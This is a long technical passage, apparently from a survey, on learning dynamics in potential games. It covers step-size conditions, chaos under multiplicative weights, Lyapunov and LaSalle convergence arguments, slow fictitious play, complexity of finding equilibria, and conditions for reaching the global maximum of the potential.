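Anagnostides and colleagues give the newest condition, η ≤ 1/L, for the whole family of regularised rules. L measures how quickly payoffs change with the players' strategies. Under this condition, the potential rises in every round by at least the squared size of the change in strategies divided by 2η. Their calculation also shows that the potential cannot fall for any η up to 2/L, although the guaranteed rise shrinks to zero at that limit.

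| Condition | Largest safe η for the two drivers |
|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8/(D(N − 1)) | 8 |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, 1/L | 4 |
| Whole outcomes, 1/Φmax | 2 |
| Cen and colleagues, 1/(2Φmax) | 1 |
| Cen and colleagues, 1/√N | 0.71 |

None of these conditions depends directly on the number of strategies, whereas earlier guarantees for gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves did. In an experiment with 4 players and 20 strategies each, Cen and colleagues could use a step size of about 1/4 for the exponential rule, while the largest step that earlier work guaranteed for gradient ascent was 1/160. The potential, including its entropy bonus, rose in every round under the exponential rule.

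*Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) extends the improvement to games in which the players' actions also change the situation they face. With the exponential rule, the number of rounds in its bound grows with √N, whereas in earlier bounds it grew at least in proportion to N.

### Two drivers who never settle

The step size of 10 in the two-driver example comes from the 2017 paper by Palaiopanos and colleagues. Their form of the exponential rule multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, and they choose ε = 1 − e^(−10), which is the same as η = 10. They prove that when both drivers start with the same probability, play approaches a cycle of period two from almost every such starting point. The linear version converges to the equilibrium with the same ε.

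The log-odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)) make the mechanism visible. The exponential rule shifts a player's log-odds by η times the difference between the two payoffs. When both drivers take the first road with probability x, its expected delay exceeds that of the second by x − 1/2. Each round therefore changes L to

L − η(σ(L) − 1/2),

where σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) is the probability x. At the equilibrium, L = 0 and σ has a slope of 1/4, so the right side has a slope of 1 − η/4. A small distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by this number in each round.

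If η is below 4, the drivers approach the equilibrium from one side. If η is between 4 and 8, they overshoot it but land closer than they started. If η is above 8, they overshoot it and land farther away.

| Round | η = 2 | η = 6 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The swings at η = 10 stop growing because the shift in L is at most η/2 = 5. They settle into swings between probabilities of about 0.145 and 0.855. The drivers then share a road about three quarters of the time, and their average cost is 0.88, compared with 0.75 at the shared equilibrium and 0.5 if they always used different roads.

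Very small steps avoid overshooting but converge slowly. With η = 0.1, each round removes only 2.5 percent of the remaining distance when play is near the equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of algorithms that set prices and place bids, describes the same trade-off for gradient methods.

The cycle requires both drivers to start with exactly the same probability of taking the first road. If their log-odds differ, the gap grows in every round by η times the difference between their probabilities. With η = 10 and starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.06 after four rounds, and the drivers end up on different roads. The equilibrium at 1/2 has the highest potential among states where both drivers have the same probability, but the potential rises as soon as their probabilities move apart.

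With unequal roads, identical starts can lead to more than a two-step cycle. Palaiopanos and colleagues set the delay per driver to 1/4 on the first road and 1.4 times that on the second, and use a far larger step, ε = 1 − e^(−40), or η = 40. The shared equilibrium is at a probability of 3/4. Each step takes the log-odds from L to L + 18 − 24σ(L), a map with slope −3.5 at the equilibrium. One path cycles through the probabilities 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83.

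Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous map of an interval to itself has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths never settle into any cycle. Any two of these paths come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart again, infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos. The theorem does not imply that a typical starting point behaves this way. Here the cycle of length three is unstable, since a small deviation from it grows more than tenfold each time around.

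### Large populations

In a very large population, every driver faces the same pair of delays, so everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount. The differences between drivers' log-odds therefore stay constant instead of growing as they do with two drivers. Overshooting then no longer depends on a coincidence of starting points.

Piliouras and colleagues examine this case for two identical routes whose delay grows with the power p of traffic. Let a be the step size times the delay on a route that carries everyone. When a exceeds 2^(p+1)/p, which is 4 for delays proportional to traffic (p = 1), the even split becomes unstable and play approaches a cycle of period two. At very large steps, nearly all drivers switch back and forth together. Each then has nearly the delay of a full route instead of (1/2)^p of it, so the average delay approaches 2^p times its minimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

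Piliouras and colleagues object that the standard convergence guarantees avoid overshooting only by dividing the learning rate by the highest possible delay, so that drivers hardly respond to the delays they experience as the population grows. The objection is that the guarantees are unrealistic, not that they are false. Whether a step is large also depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) points out that multiplying all delays by a constant and dividing the step size by the same constant leaves every path unchanged. It also proves that learning is chaotic at large steps when one of two routes has a delay that grows with traffic and the other has a fixed delay.

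*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that all approach the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks, using congestion games in which members of a population meet in pairs and choose between two strategies.

| Rule | Large time steps |
|---|---|
| Linear multiplicative weights | Play converges |
| Imitation in rounds | Play converges, repels from equilibrium or becomes chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies |
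| Exponential multiplicative weights | Every equilibrium becomes unstable, and play becomes chaotic except in a symmetric case |

Near an equilibrium where a share p uses the first strategy, the update maps for imitation and the exponential rule have the same slope, 1 − ηcp(1 − p), where c is the rate at which the first strategy's payoff advantage shrinks as its share grows. Imitation also has a maximum step size, because the shares must stay between 0 and 1, and in some games this maximum is below the step size at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. The linear rule divides the correction by 1 plus η times the equilibrium payoff. With non-negative payoffs, this keeps the slope between 0 and 1, so a population near the equilibrium does not overshoot at any step size.

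Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also report that later work extended the 2017 result on chaos to all two-player, two-strategy congestion games. According to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), complex behaviour persists when drivers have different learning rates or adapt them over time, but gradually forgetting old payoffs can prevent chaos under certain conditions.

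### Averaging best responses

Jensen's inequality can control simultaneous moves directly if the potential is a concave function of everyone's choices together. Let x be the current state, and let yⁱ be the state that would result if player i alone switched to a best response. Now let all N players move at once, but only 1/N of the way. The new state is

x + (1/N) Σᵢ (yⁱ − x) = (1/N) Σᵢ yⁱ,

which is the average of the N single-player moves. Since the potential is concave,

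Φ((1/N) Σᵢ yⁱ) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(yⁱ) ≥ Φ(x).

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because no player's best response lowers the potential. The same argument covers steps smaller than 1/N, since the new state is then a weighted average of x and the states yⁱ.

Suppose two transmitters each divide one unit of power between two identical receiving nodes, and the potential is the sum over the nodes of ln(1 + total power received). Both currently send 0.9 to the first node. Each one's best response is to send 0.1 there, which would equalise the nodes if the other kept its allocation fixed. If both respond fully, the imbalance reverses, and they switch back in the next round. If both move halfway to their best responses, each sends 0.5 to each node, and the potential rises from 1.21 to its maximum of 1.39.

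Engineers call the best response in such problems water-filling, because a transmitter spreads power over its channels the way water fills an uneven vessel, with more going where noise and interference are low. *Optimal Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory* (2007) describes an algorithm in which all users water-fill at once against the previous round's interference, and a smoothed version in which each user keeps part of its previous allocation. This simultaneous updating is an instance of the Jacobi scheme from parallel computing. In *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009), partial moves towards the best response converge if the step is small enough, even in cases where full moves do not.

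*Averaged Iterative Water-Filling Algorithm* (2011) allows a related rule, in which each user's allocation is the average of all their water-filling solutions so far. The move in round t then covers 1/(t + 1) of the distance to the newest solution. With N users, this fraction is at most 1/N from round N − 1 onwards, so in a game with a concave potential and exact best responses, the potential could not fall from then on.

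The 1/N rule is also an example of minorization–maximization, a general method that, at each step, replaces the function to be maximised with a simpler one that lies below it and touches it at the current state. Raising the simpler function raises the original by at least as much. Jensen's inequality gives such a function, with a separate term for each player, and maximising it moves every player 1/N of the way to a best response. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, apply the method to games with a strictly concave potential, using a coordinator who passes aggregate information to the players. They prove that the method reaches the maximum of the potential even when payoffs have kinks, whereas best responses may stop at a lower value.

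Without concavity, the 1/N rule can fail. Suppose the potential is 0 now, 1 if exactly one of two players switches, and −10 if both do. Each player's best response is to switch. Under the rule, each switches with probability 1/2, so the four outcomes are equally likely and the expected potential falls from 0 to (0 + 1 + 1 − 10)/4 = −2.

This is the usual situation when players randomise over finitely many strategies. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so all its curvature comes from interactions between players. If the potential curves down when two players move in one pair of directions, it curves up when one of them reverses direction. The expected potential is therefore concave only if the players' choices do not interact. The 1/N argument is useful for continuous choices such as transmission power, but for mixed strategies the step has to shrink as the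 interaction gets stronger. In the example, if both players switch with probability t, the expected potential is 2t − 12t², which is positive only when t is below 1/6.

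## From a rising potential to convergence

A potential that never falls must approach a limiting value, because it cannot exceed its maximum. This alone does not guarantee that the state converges, or that its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Two theorems about dynamical systems partly fill this gap. Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 theorem covers paths that start near a maximizer, and Joseph LaSalle's 1960 theorem covers paths from any starting state.

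### Staying near a maximizer

Lyapunov's direct method applies to a strict local maximizer, a state q with a higher potential than every other state nearby. On any small enough sphere around q, the highest potential m is below f(q). A path that starts close enough to q has an initial potential above m, and it can never reach the sphere because its potential would have to fall. Paths that start near q therefore stay near q, a property called Lyapunov stability.

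In the A/B game, the potential is 1 when everyone plays A, 0.815 when 90 percent do, and 0.66 when 80 percent do. A population that starts with 90 percent on A can therefore never drop to 80 percent under any rule that raises the potential.

If the potential is also a strict Lyapunov function and there are no other rest points near q, paths that start close to q converge to it. This stronger property is called asymptotic stability. If there were other rest points near q, a path could stop at one of them instead.

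The equilibrium at one third is the unique minimum of the potential, so no path that starts elsewhere can reach or approach it.

### Why every path approaches the rest points

LaSalle's invariance principle requires a closed and bounded state space, and the set of all population states is closed and bounded. A point z is a limit point of a path if the path comes arbitrarily close to z at arbitrarily late times. In such a space, every path has at least one limit point, and the distance from the path to the set of its limit points shrinks to zero.

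Now suppose that f is a strict Lyapunov function, and let c be the value that f approaches along the path. Since f is continuous, it equals c at every limit point. Let z be a limit point, and let y be the state that the dynamics reach from z after a time s. The original path comes arbitrarily close to z at arbitrarily late times, and a time s later it is arbitrarily close to y. So y is also a limit point, and f equals c there too. This holds for every s, so f is constant along the path from z. Since f rises whenever the state moves, z must be a rest point.

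Cycles are impossible because the potential cannot return to an earlier value once it has risen. A path cannot spiral towards a cycle either, since every limit point must be a rest point and the states on a cycle are not. The same reasoning rules out chaos. It also applies to learning in rounds, provided that the next state depends continuously on the current one and the potential rises whenever the state changes.

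### Rest points that are not equilibria

For the replicator dynamics, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) combines this argument with Jensen's inequality and credits the result to Fischer and Vöcking. But the limit may be a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, such as a population made up only of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, any state in which each radio transmitter sends all its power to one node is a rest point, even if that node is a poor choice.

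Sandholm excludes such states with a second condition on the learning rule, noncomplacency, which requires every rest point to be a Nash equilibrium. Positive correlation already guarantees that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a Nash equilibrium, the strategies in use all have the highest payoff, so no movement can have a positive inner product with payoffs, and the state must be at rest. Under both conditions, which the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics satisfy, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

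Sandholm's Theorem 4.5 shows that, under positive correlation, the limit points of a path from any starting state form a closed, connected set of rest points. If the rule is also noncomplacent, these limit points are all Nash equilibria.

His Theorem 4.4 concerns the local stability of local maximizer sets, which are connected sets of states where the potential is constant and higher than at all other nearby states. Under positive correlation, every local maximizer set is Lyapunov stable. If noncomplacency also holds, a local maximizer set that is isolated, meaning that it has no other equilibria nearby, attracts every path that starts close to it. Conversely, a set is an isolated local maximizer set if it attracts all nearby paths, contains no smaller set that does so, and contains a smooth curve between any two of its points.

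### From a set to a point

Approaching a set of rest points is weaker than converging to one of them. Consider a state that moves in a disc, at distance r from the centre and angle θ, according to

ṙ = r(1 − r)², θ̇ = 1 − r.

The rest points are the centre and every point on the circle r = 1, and r² is a strict Lyapunov function. A path that starts elsewhere approaches the circle, with 1 − r shrinking roughly like 1/t. Its angle grows like log t, without bound, so the path keeps circling forever but more and more slowly. The total time elapsed at the end of each lap is about 535 times the total at the end of the previous lap.

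This cannot happen if every rest point is isolated, because a connected set of isolated points contains only one point. Each path in the A/B game therefore converges to 0, 1/3 or 1. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) point out in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* that even congestion games with linear delays can have continuous families of equilibria, for example when N drivers choose among N identical roads and N is at least 4.

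A large population gives a simpler example. Suppose that a trip has two legs, with roads a and b on the first and roads c and d on the second, and that the delay on each road equals the share of drivers on it. In equilibrium, half the drivers use each road. This happens whenever a share s of drivers takes each of the routes ac and bd and a share 1/2 − s takes each of the routes ad and bc, so every s from 0 to 1/2 gives an equilibrium. Sandholm infers from increasing delays that the potential is strictly concave and the equilibrium unique. Both claims are true of the traffic on each road but not, in general, of the shares on each route.

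Under the replicator dynamics, the product of the shares on ac and bd divided by the product of the shares on ad and bc stays constant, because ac and bd together use every road once, as do ad and bc. If 40 percent of drivers start on ac and 20 percent on each of the other routes, this ratio is 2, and the drivers settle with 29.3 percent on each of ac and bd and 20.7 percent on each of ad and bc.

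### Relative entropy as a second Lyapunov function

To prove convergence to a point in general, Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the relative entropy of an equilibrium q from the current state. For a single population it is

H(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/xᵢ),

and under the replicator dynamics it changes at the rate

dH/dt = −Σᵢ qᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) = −Σᵢ (qᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ.

Relative entropy falls whenever the mixture q would earn more than the population's current average. If the potential f is concave, its tangent plane at the current state x lies on or above its graph, so q's payoff advantage, Σᵢ (qᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ, is at least f(q) − f(x). Every equilibrium of a concave potential is a global maximizer, so f(q) − f(x) is never negative for any equilibrium q. Relative entropy therefore never rises.

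The potential has the same value at every equilibrium, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The relative entropy H is zero only at q. Mertikopoulos and colleagues first show that a path starting with every strategy in use approaches the set of equilibria, then choose one of the path's limit points as q. The path comes arbitrarily close to q, so H comes arbitrarily close to zero. Because H never rises, it must tend to zero, and the path converges to q.

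In the transmitter game, the equilibrium is unique with probability one when the channel qualities are random, although the potential is generally not strictly concave. The entropy argument also covers the exceptional cases with many equilibria. If a transmitter starts by sending nothing to some nodes, it never sends to them, and play converges to the equilibrium of the smaller game without those options.

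When the potential is not concave, the argument works only locally. In the A/B game, the relative entropy of the all-A state is −ln x, which falls at the rate (1 − x)(3x − 1), so it decreases only if more than a third of the population plays A. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2022) states that every strict local maximizer q is evolutionarily stable, which means that Σᵢ (qᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ is positive at all states x near q. This claim is true when payoffs are linear in the shares, but it can fail if the maximizer lies on a curved ridge, as for the function −(y − x²)² − x¹⁰ at the origin. Lyapunov's method with the potential itself still works there.

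Panageas and Piliouras prove convergence to a point in two classes of games whose potentials need not be concave. One is congestion games with linear delays and finitely many players. The other is network coordination games, in which the players are the nodes of a graph, each pair of neighbours plays a common-payoff game, and each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games.

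Let q be a limit point of the path, and let H be the sum of the players' relative entropies of q from their current strategies. Write pᵢₐ for player i's current probability of strategy a, vᵢₐ for the payoff that a would have at q, and v̄ᵢ for player i's average payoff at q. With the signs changed from costs to payoffs, their identity is

dH/dt = 2[Φ(p) − Φ(q)] + Σᵢₐ pᵢₐ(v̄ᵢ − vᵢₐ).

The identity relies on players interacting only in pairs, which lets us replace the payoffs of q's strategies against p with those of p's strategies against q. The first term is negative because the potential is still rising towards Φ(q). In the sum, the only positive terms come from strategies whose payoff at q would be below average.

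Panageas and Piliouras therefore add to H twice the total probability of those inferior strategies. Near q, each such probability shrinks at a relative rate of nearly v̄ᵢ − vᵢₐ, so the added term falls fast enough to outweigh the positive terms. The corrected function is zero only at q and decreases throughout a neighbourhood of q. Once the path is close enough to q, it stays nearby and the function falls to zero.

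If every strategy starts in use and the dynamics converge to a point, that point is an equilibrium. Otherwise, some strategy unused at the limit would earn a higher payoff, and its share would grow near the limit instead of shrinking to zero, just as with linear multiplicative weights.

### Fast near a maximizer, slow near other rest points

The variance identity implies that the total time during which the variance of payoffs exceeds v is at most the range of the potential divided by v. For the A/B game, the range is 2/3, so the variance can exceed 0.01 for at most 67 units of time. The bound does not determine when the variance exceeds v, and a small variance does not imply that an equilibrium is near.

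Close to the all-A state, the share on B shrinks at a relative rate of 2 per unit of time. Near the equilibrium at one third, the distance from it grows at a relative rate of only 2/3. The time needed to reach 99 percent on A therefore depends heavily on the starting share.

| Starting share on A | Time to reach 99 percent |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.3 |
| 1/3 + 0.001 | 10.7 |
| 1/3 + 0.000001 | 21.1 |

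The time grows without bound as the starting point approaches one third. Paths also move slowly near rest points that are not equilibria. For example, in the large-population Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, if one person in a million defects at first, defectors take about 7 units of time to become half the population.

Best response dynamics leave unstable equilibria faster. In the A/B game, the share playing B shrinks at a constant relative rate as soon as more than a third of the population plays A. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) prove in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* that these dynamics converge to the set of Nash equilibria at an exponential rate from almost every starting state. This settled a conjecture by Christopher Harris. In almost every potential game with finitely many players and strategies, the limit is a pure equilibrium.

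No single convergence rate holds for every starting point, because a path can reach a mixed equilibrium in finite time and stay there for any length of time before moving on. Swenson and colleagues show that such starting points are rare. Near a typical mixed equilibrium, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, while the remaining rise is at most proportional to the squared distance. A path that converges there must therefore arrive in finite time. But the dynamics cannot shrink a set of positive volume to zero volume in finite time, so the starting points that lead there form a set of zero volume.

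### Potential games where learning takes exponentially long

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, is the discrete counterpart of the best response dynamics. In each round, every player chooses a best response to the average of the others' past choices. Monderer and Shapley proved that these averages converge to Nash equilibria in potential games, but they did not bound how long this takes.

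Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct two-player common-payoff games in which it takes extremely long. With six strategies each, the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
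| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Play starts in the lower left corner and spirals inward through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, ..., 11, where it reaches the only equilibrium. Until then, one player could always gain 1 by switching, but that player responds to the whole history. When play reaches the payoff 5, for example, row 5 would have earned a total of 140 against the column player's past choices, while row 2 would have earned nothing. Row 2 now earns 6 per round and row 5 earns 5, so row 2 needs 141 rounds to overtake.

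If players keep their current strategy in a tie, the stages last 1, 2, 7, 28, 141, 846, 5,923, 47,384, 426,457 and 4,264,570 rounds. The payoff never falls, yet the players first reach the equilibrium after about 4.7 million rounds. With eight strategies, they would need more than 100 billion rounds. In general, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ for n strategies, no matter how the players break ties.

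Randomised learning rules can also converge slowly. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that follow the regularised leader never lowers the potential when its steps are small, but they also prove that rules of this kind can need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to come near an equilibrium in a two-player potential game with m strategies each. The result covers exponential multiplicative weights, and it holds for constant step sizes and for many that shrink over time. In potential games with n players and two strategies each, fictitious play can need a number of rounds exponential in 2ⁿ.

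Follow the regularised leader can also get stuck far from any equilibrium, at what Anagnostides and colleagues call spurious fixed points. Suppose a player's penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities and the step size is 1. If strategy A has a payoff of 1 and strategy B has a payoff of 0 for 100 rounds, the player ends up choosing A with certainty. If the payoffs then swap, the player still chooses A for the next 100 rounds, because A's total payoff is still higher. LaSalle's argument does not apply to the player's strategy alone, since the next strategy also depends on the total payoffs, which can grow without limit.

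Anagnostides and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds to convergence when players update in turn, and only if the new strategy is better by some minimum amount. With any learning rule whose average regret vanishes, these players reach an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching, after a number of rounds at most exponential in roughly 1/ε².

Fictitious play can also be slow in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the distance shrinks only like t^(−1/k), which contradicts the conjecture when k is above 2.

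### Equilibria that are hard for any algorithm

A different learning rule might avoid these delays, but complexity theory suggests that no rule is fast in all potential games. In 2004, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium in a network congestion game is complete for PLS, the class of problems of finding a state that no single small change can improve. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PLS, and no one knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

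Finding a mixed equilibrium could be easier than finding a pure one, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, showed that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is complete for a smaller class, CLS (continuous local search). A typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. Their proof used groups of five interacting players and strategies that need not be paths through a network.

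Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) remove both restrictions in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. They prove that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when drivers choose paths through a road network, even if each road's delay is proportional to its traffic. The same holds for network coordination games with two strategies per player. These include the games for which Panageas and Piliouras proved that the replicator dynamics always converge to a point, so a guarantee of convergence does not imply that an equilibrium is easy to find.

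The proof starts from the CLS-complete problem of finding a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of a quadratic function. The potential of a network coordination game contains no squared variables, so Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan represent each variable by two copies and replace its square with the product of the copies. The copies may disagree at an equilibrium of the new game, so the construction also includes control variables. If some control lies strictly between 0 and 1, the copies directly give a solution to the original problem. If all controls are 0 or 1, they encode a local minimum on a fine grid, which also leads to a solution.

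These results concern exact equilibria, or errors that are exponentially small in the size of the game. For larger errors, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that projected gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium. The exponential lower bound for follow the regularised leader still holds when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially with the number of strategies.

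## When the limit is the global maximum

Learning can converge to an equilibrium with a low payoff. In the large-population A/B game, every start with less than a third of the population on A ends with everyone on B, where the average payoff is 1 instead of the 2 they would get if everyone played A. No rule that raises the potential can prevent this, because to reach the better state the population would have to pass through a share of one third on A, where the potential is lowest.

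### When every start leads to the maximum

Let f be a potential with continuous derivatives, and let f* be its highest value. The gap f* − f(x) shrinks to zero from every starting state under three conditions:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a global maximizer of f.
2. The learning rule is positively correlated, so f rises whenever the state moves.
3. The learning rule is noncomplacent, so the state rests only at Nash equilibria.

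The limit points of every path are Nash equilibria by LaSalle's principle and the third condition, and f equals f* at all of them by the first condition. Since f never falls along a path, it approaches f*. The gap f* − f is therefore a decreasing Lyapunov function that is zero exactly at the equilibria.

The first condition is also necessary for the gap to close from every start, because under a positively correlated rule, a population that starts at an inferior Nash equilibrium stays there. A weaker condition can be enough for almost every start to lead to the maximum. For example, if matching on B also paid 2 in the A/B game, the even split would be an equilibrium with the lowest potential, but every other start would lead to one of the two global maximizers.

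The replicator dynamics violate the third condition. Sandholm notes that his results carry over to replicator paths that avoid the boundary of the state space, but a path can start in the interior and approach the boundary. The gap still closes if the potential is concave, or if such a path converges to a single point, because that point is then a Nash equilibrium.

### Concave potentials

Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, proves that every equilibrium is a global maximizer if the potential is concave. At an equilibrium y, no mixture x of strategies earns more than the population's average, so

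Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)Fᵢ(y) ≤ 0.

This sum is the slope of f at y in the direction from y to x. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so f(x) is at most f(y) plus this slope. Since the slope is not positive, f(x) is at most f(y). Without concavity, the slope describes how f behaves only near y.

For the replicator dynamics, concavity also gives a speed. Let q be a global maximizer and H the relative entropy of q from the current state. The previous section showed that H falls at a rate of at least f* − f(x). H cannot fall below zero, so the gap, added up over time, can never exceed the initial value H(0). The gap also never grows, so after a time t

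f* − f(x(t)) ≤ H(0)/t.

If all n strategies start with equal shares, H(0) is at most ln n. With 1,000 strategies, the gap is then below 0.07 after 100 units of time. If q puts positive weight on a strategy that nobody plays at the start, H(0) is infinite and the bound gives no information.

Traffic models are the main source of concave potentials. When delays grow with traffic, the potential of a congestion game with a large population is concave, so every path that starts with all routes in use converges to the maximum. But the state that maximizes the potential may not be the best one for drivers, as in Pigou's two-road example.

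Sandholm's tolls make the potential equal to minus the total travel time. The potential is then concave under his condition that delays not be too concave, because that condition makes the second derivative of the total delay on a road, 2c′(u) + u·c″(u), positive.

Common-payoff matching is less likely to produce a concave potential. If each player earns a when both play A, d when both play B, and b when they play differently, the second derivative of the potential is a + d − 2b. The potential is therefore concave only if b is at least the average of a and d. In the A/B game, b is 0 and the second derivative is 3.

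### A unique equilibrium

If a game with a continuous potential has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is the global maximizer of the potential, even if the potential is not concave. The potential must have a global maximizer because it is continuous, and every global maximizer is an equilibrium. Sandholm uses this argument in his Theorem 5.5. Under a positively correlated and noncomplacent rule, every path converges to the unique equilibrium. If payoffs are also homogeneous of a degree above −1, the potential is proportional to the aggregate payoff, so the equilibrium has the highest aggregate payoff.

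Suppose two people who meet earn 3 each if both play A, 1 each if they differ, and 0 if both play B. If a share x of people play A, then A pays 1 + 2x on average and B pays x. The potential x + x²/2 is convex, but A always pays more, so everyone plays A in the only equilibrium. The average payoff rises to its maximum of 3 as long as some people start on A.

### Gradient dominance

A third sufficient condition limits how flat the potential can be away from its maximum. Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues (2026) need such a condition in *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* because their players follow prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they avoid risk when they stand to gain but accept it when they stand to lose. Their value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so the potential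 is generally not concave.

Each player in their model chooses a number from an interval. If the interval had no ends, their condition would be the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

½ |∇Φ(x)|² ≥ μ (Φ* − Φ(x)),

for some μ > 0, where ∇Φ is the gradient of the potential Φ and Φ* is its highest value. The gradient can then be zero only at a global maximizer. For example, −x² − 3 sin²x curves upwards in places, but its only stationary point is its maximum at zero. Because players can be at an end of their interval, the paper uses a "proximal" version, which replaces the left side with a measure of how much a limited step within the allowed range could gain.

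The learning rule is again minorization–maximization. Here the simpler function that the players maximise in each round is concave and has the same slope as the potential at the current state. If the curvature of these functions is bounded, each round removes at least a fixed fraction μ/L of the gap, where L is the larger of the curvature bound and a constant from the proximal condition. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times its initial size. The theorem assumes the inequality, so anyone applying it must check that the game satisfies the inequality. The theorem also covers only this rule, which relies on a coordinator.

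The variance identity suggests a similar condition for the replicator dynamics. If the variance of payoffs is at least κ times the gap, the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). This cannot hold in all states, because the variance is zero whenever everyone uses the same strategy. But it can hold in the region that a path crosses. In the A/B game, the ratio of the variance to the gap is

2x(3x − 1)²/(1 + 3x).

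It equals 0.1 at the even split and rises to 2 as x approaches 1. Starting from an even split, the gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 10 percent per unit of time, and much faster towards the end.

### Mixed strategies in finite games

These conditions usually fail when finitely many players randomise over finitely many strategies. In the two-player A/B game, let x and y be the players' probabilities of A. The expected potential is

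Φ(x, y) = 3xy − x − y + 1.

At the mixed equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/3, the potential equals 2/3. It rises by 3e² if both players raise their probability by a small amount e, and falls by 3e² if one raises it by e and the other lowers it by e. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of the potential.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that this is typical. The expected potential is linear in each player's own mixed strategy, so its matrix of second derivatives has zeros on the diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If any eigenvalue is non-zero, at least one is positive, and the potential rises in the corresponding direction. Every mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, unless all second derivatives among the strategies in use are zero.

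Almost all paths avoid saddle points, but a more serious problem is that they can converge to a pure equilibrium whose potential is below the global maximum. A pure equilibrium where every player would strictly lose by switching alone is a local maximizer of the expected potential, and all paths that start near enough converge to it. If a game has two such equilibria with different potentials, as the A/B game does, a set of starting points with positive volume leads to the one with lower potential. The first condition holds mainly in games with a single equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

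### The largest clique

Even a cleverer learning rule is unlikely to always find the highest average payoff, as a problem about graphs shows. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge. Suppose each member of a population picks a vertex, and two people who meet earn 1 each if an edge joins their vertices, 1/2 if they picked the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. If the population is spread evenly over a clique of k vertices, the average payoff is 1 − 1/(2k).

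Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus showed in 1965 that the largest clique determines the maximum of a very similar function that lacks the payoff of 1/2. *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Avrachenkov and Borkar, 2018) explains that with this payoff, the strict local maximizers correspond to the maximal cliques, which no further vertex can join. The global maximizer is an even spread over the largest clique.

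The replicator dynamics always raise the average payoff in this game, but they can stop at a small clique. Suppose the graph consists of a triangle and a separate pair of joined vertices. If a share s of the population is spread evenly over the pair and the rest evenly over the triangle, people on the pair earn 3s/4 and people on the triangle earn 5(1 − s)/6. If s is above 10/19, the whole population moves toward the pair, and the average payoff ends at 3/4 instead of 5/6.

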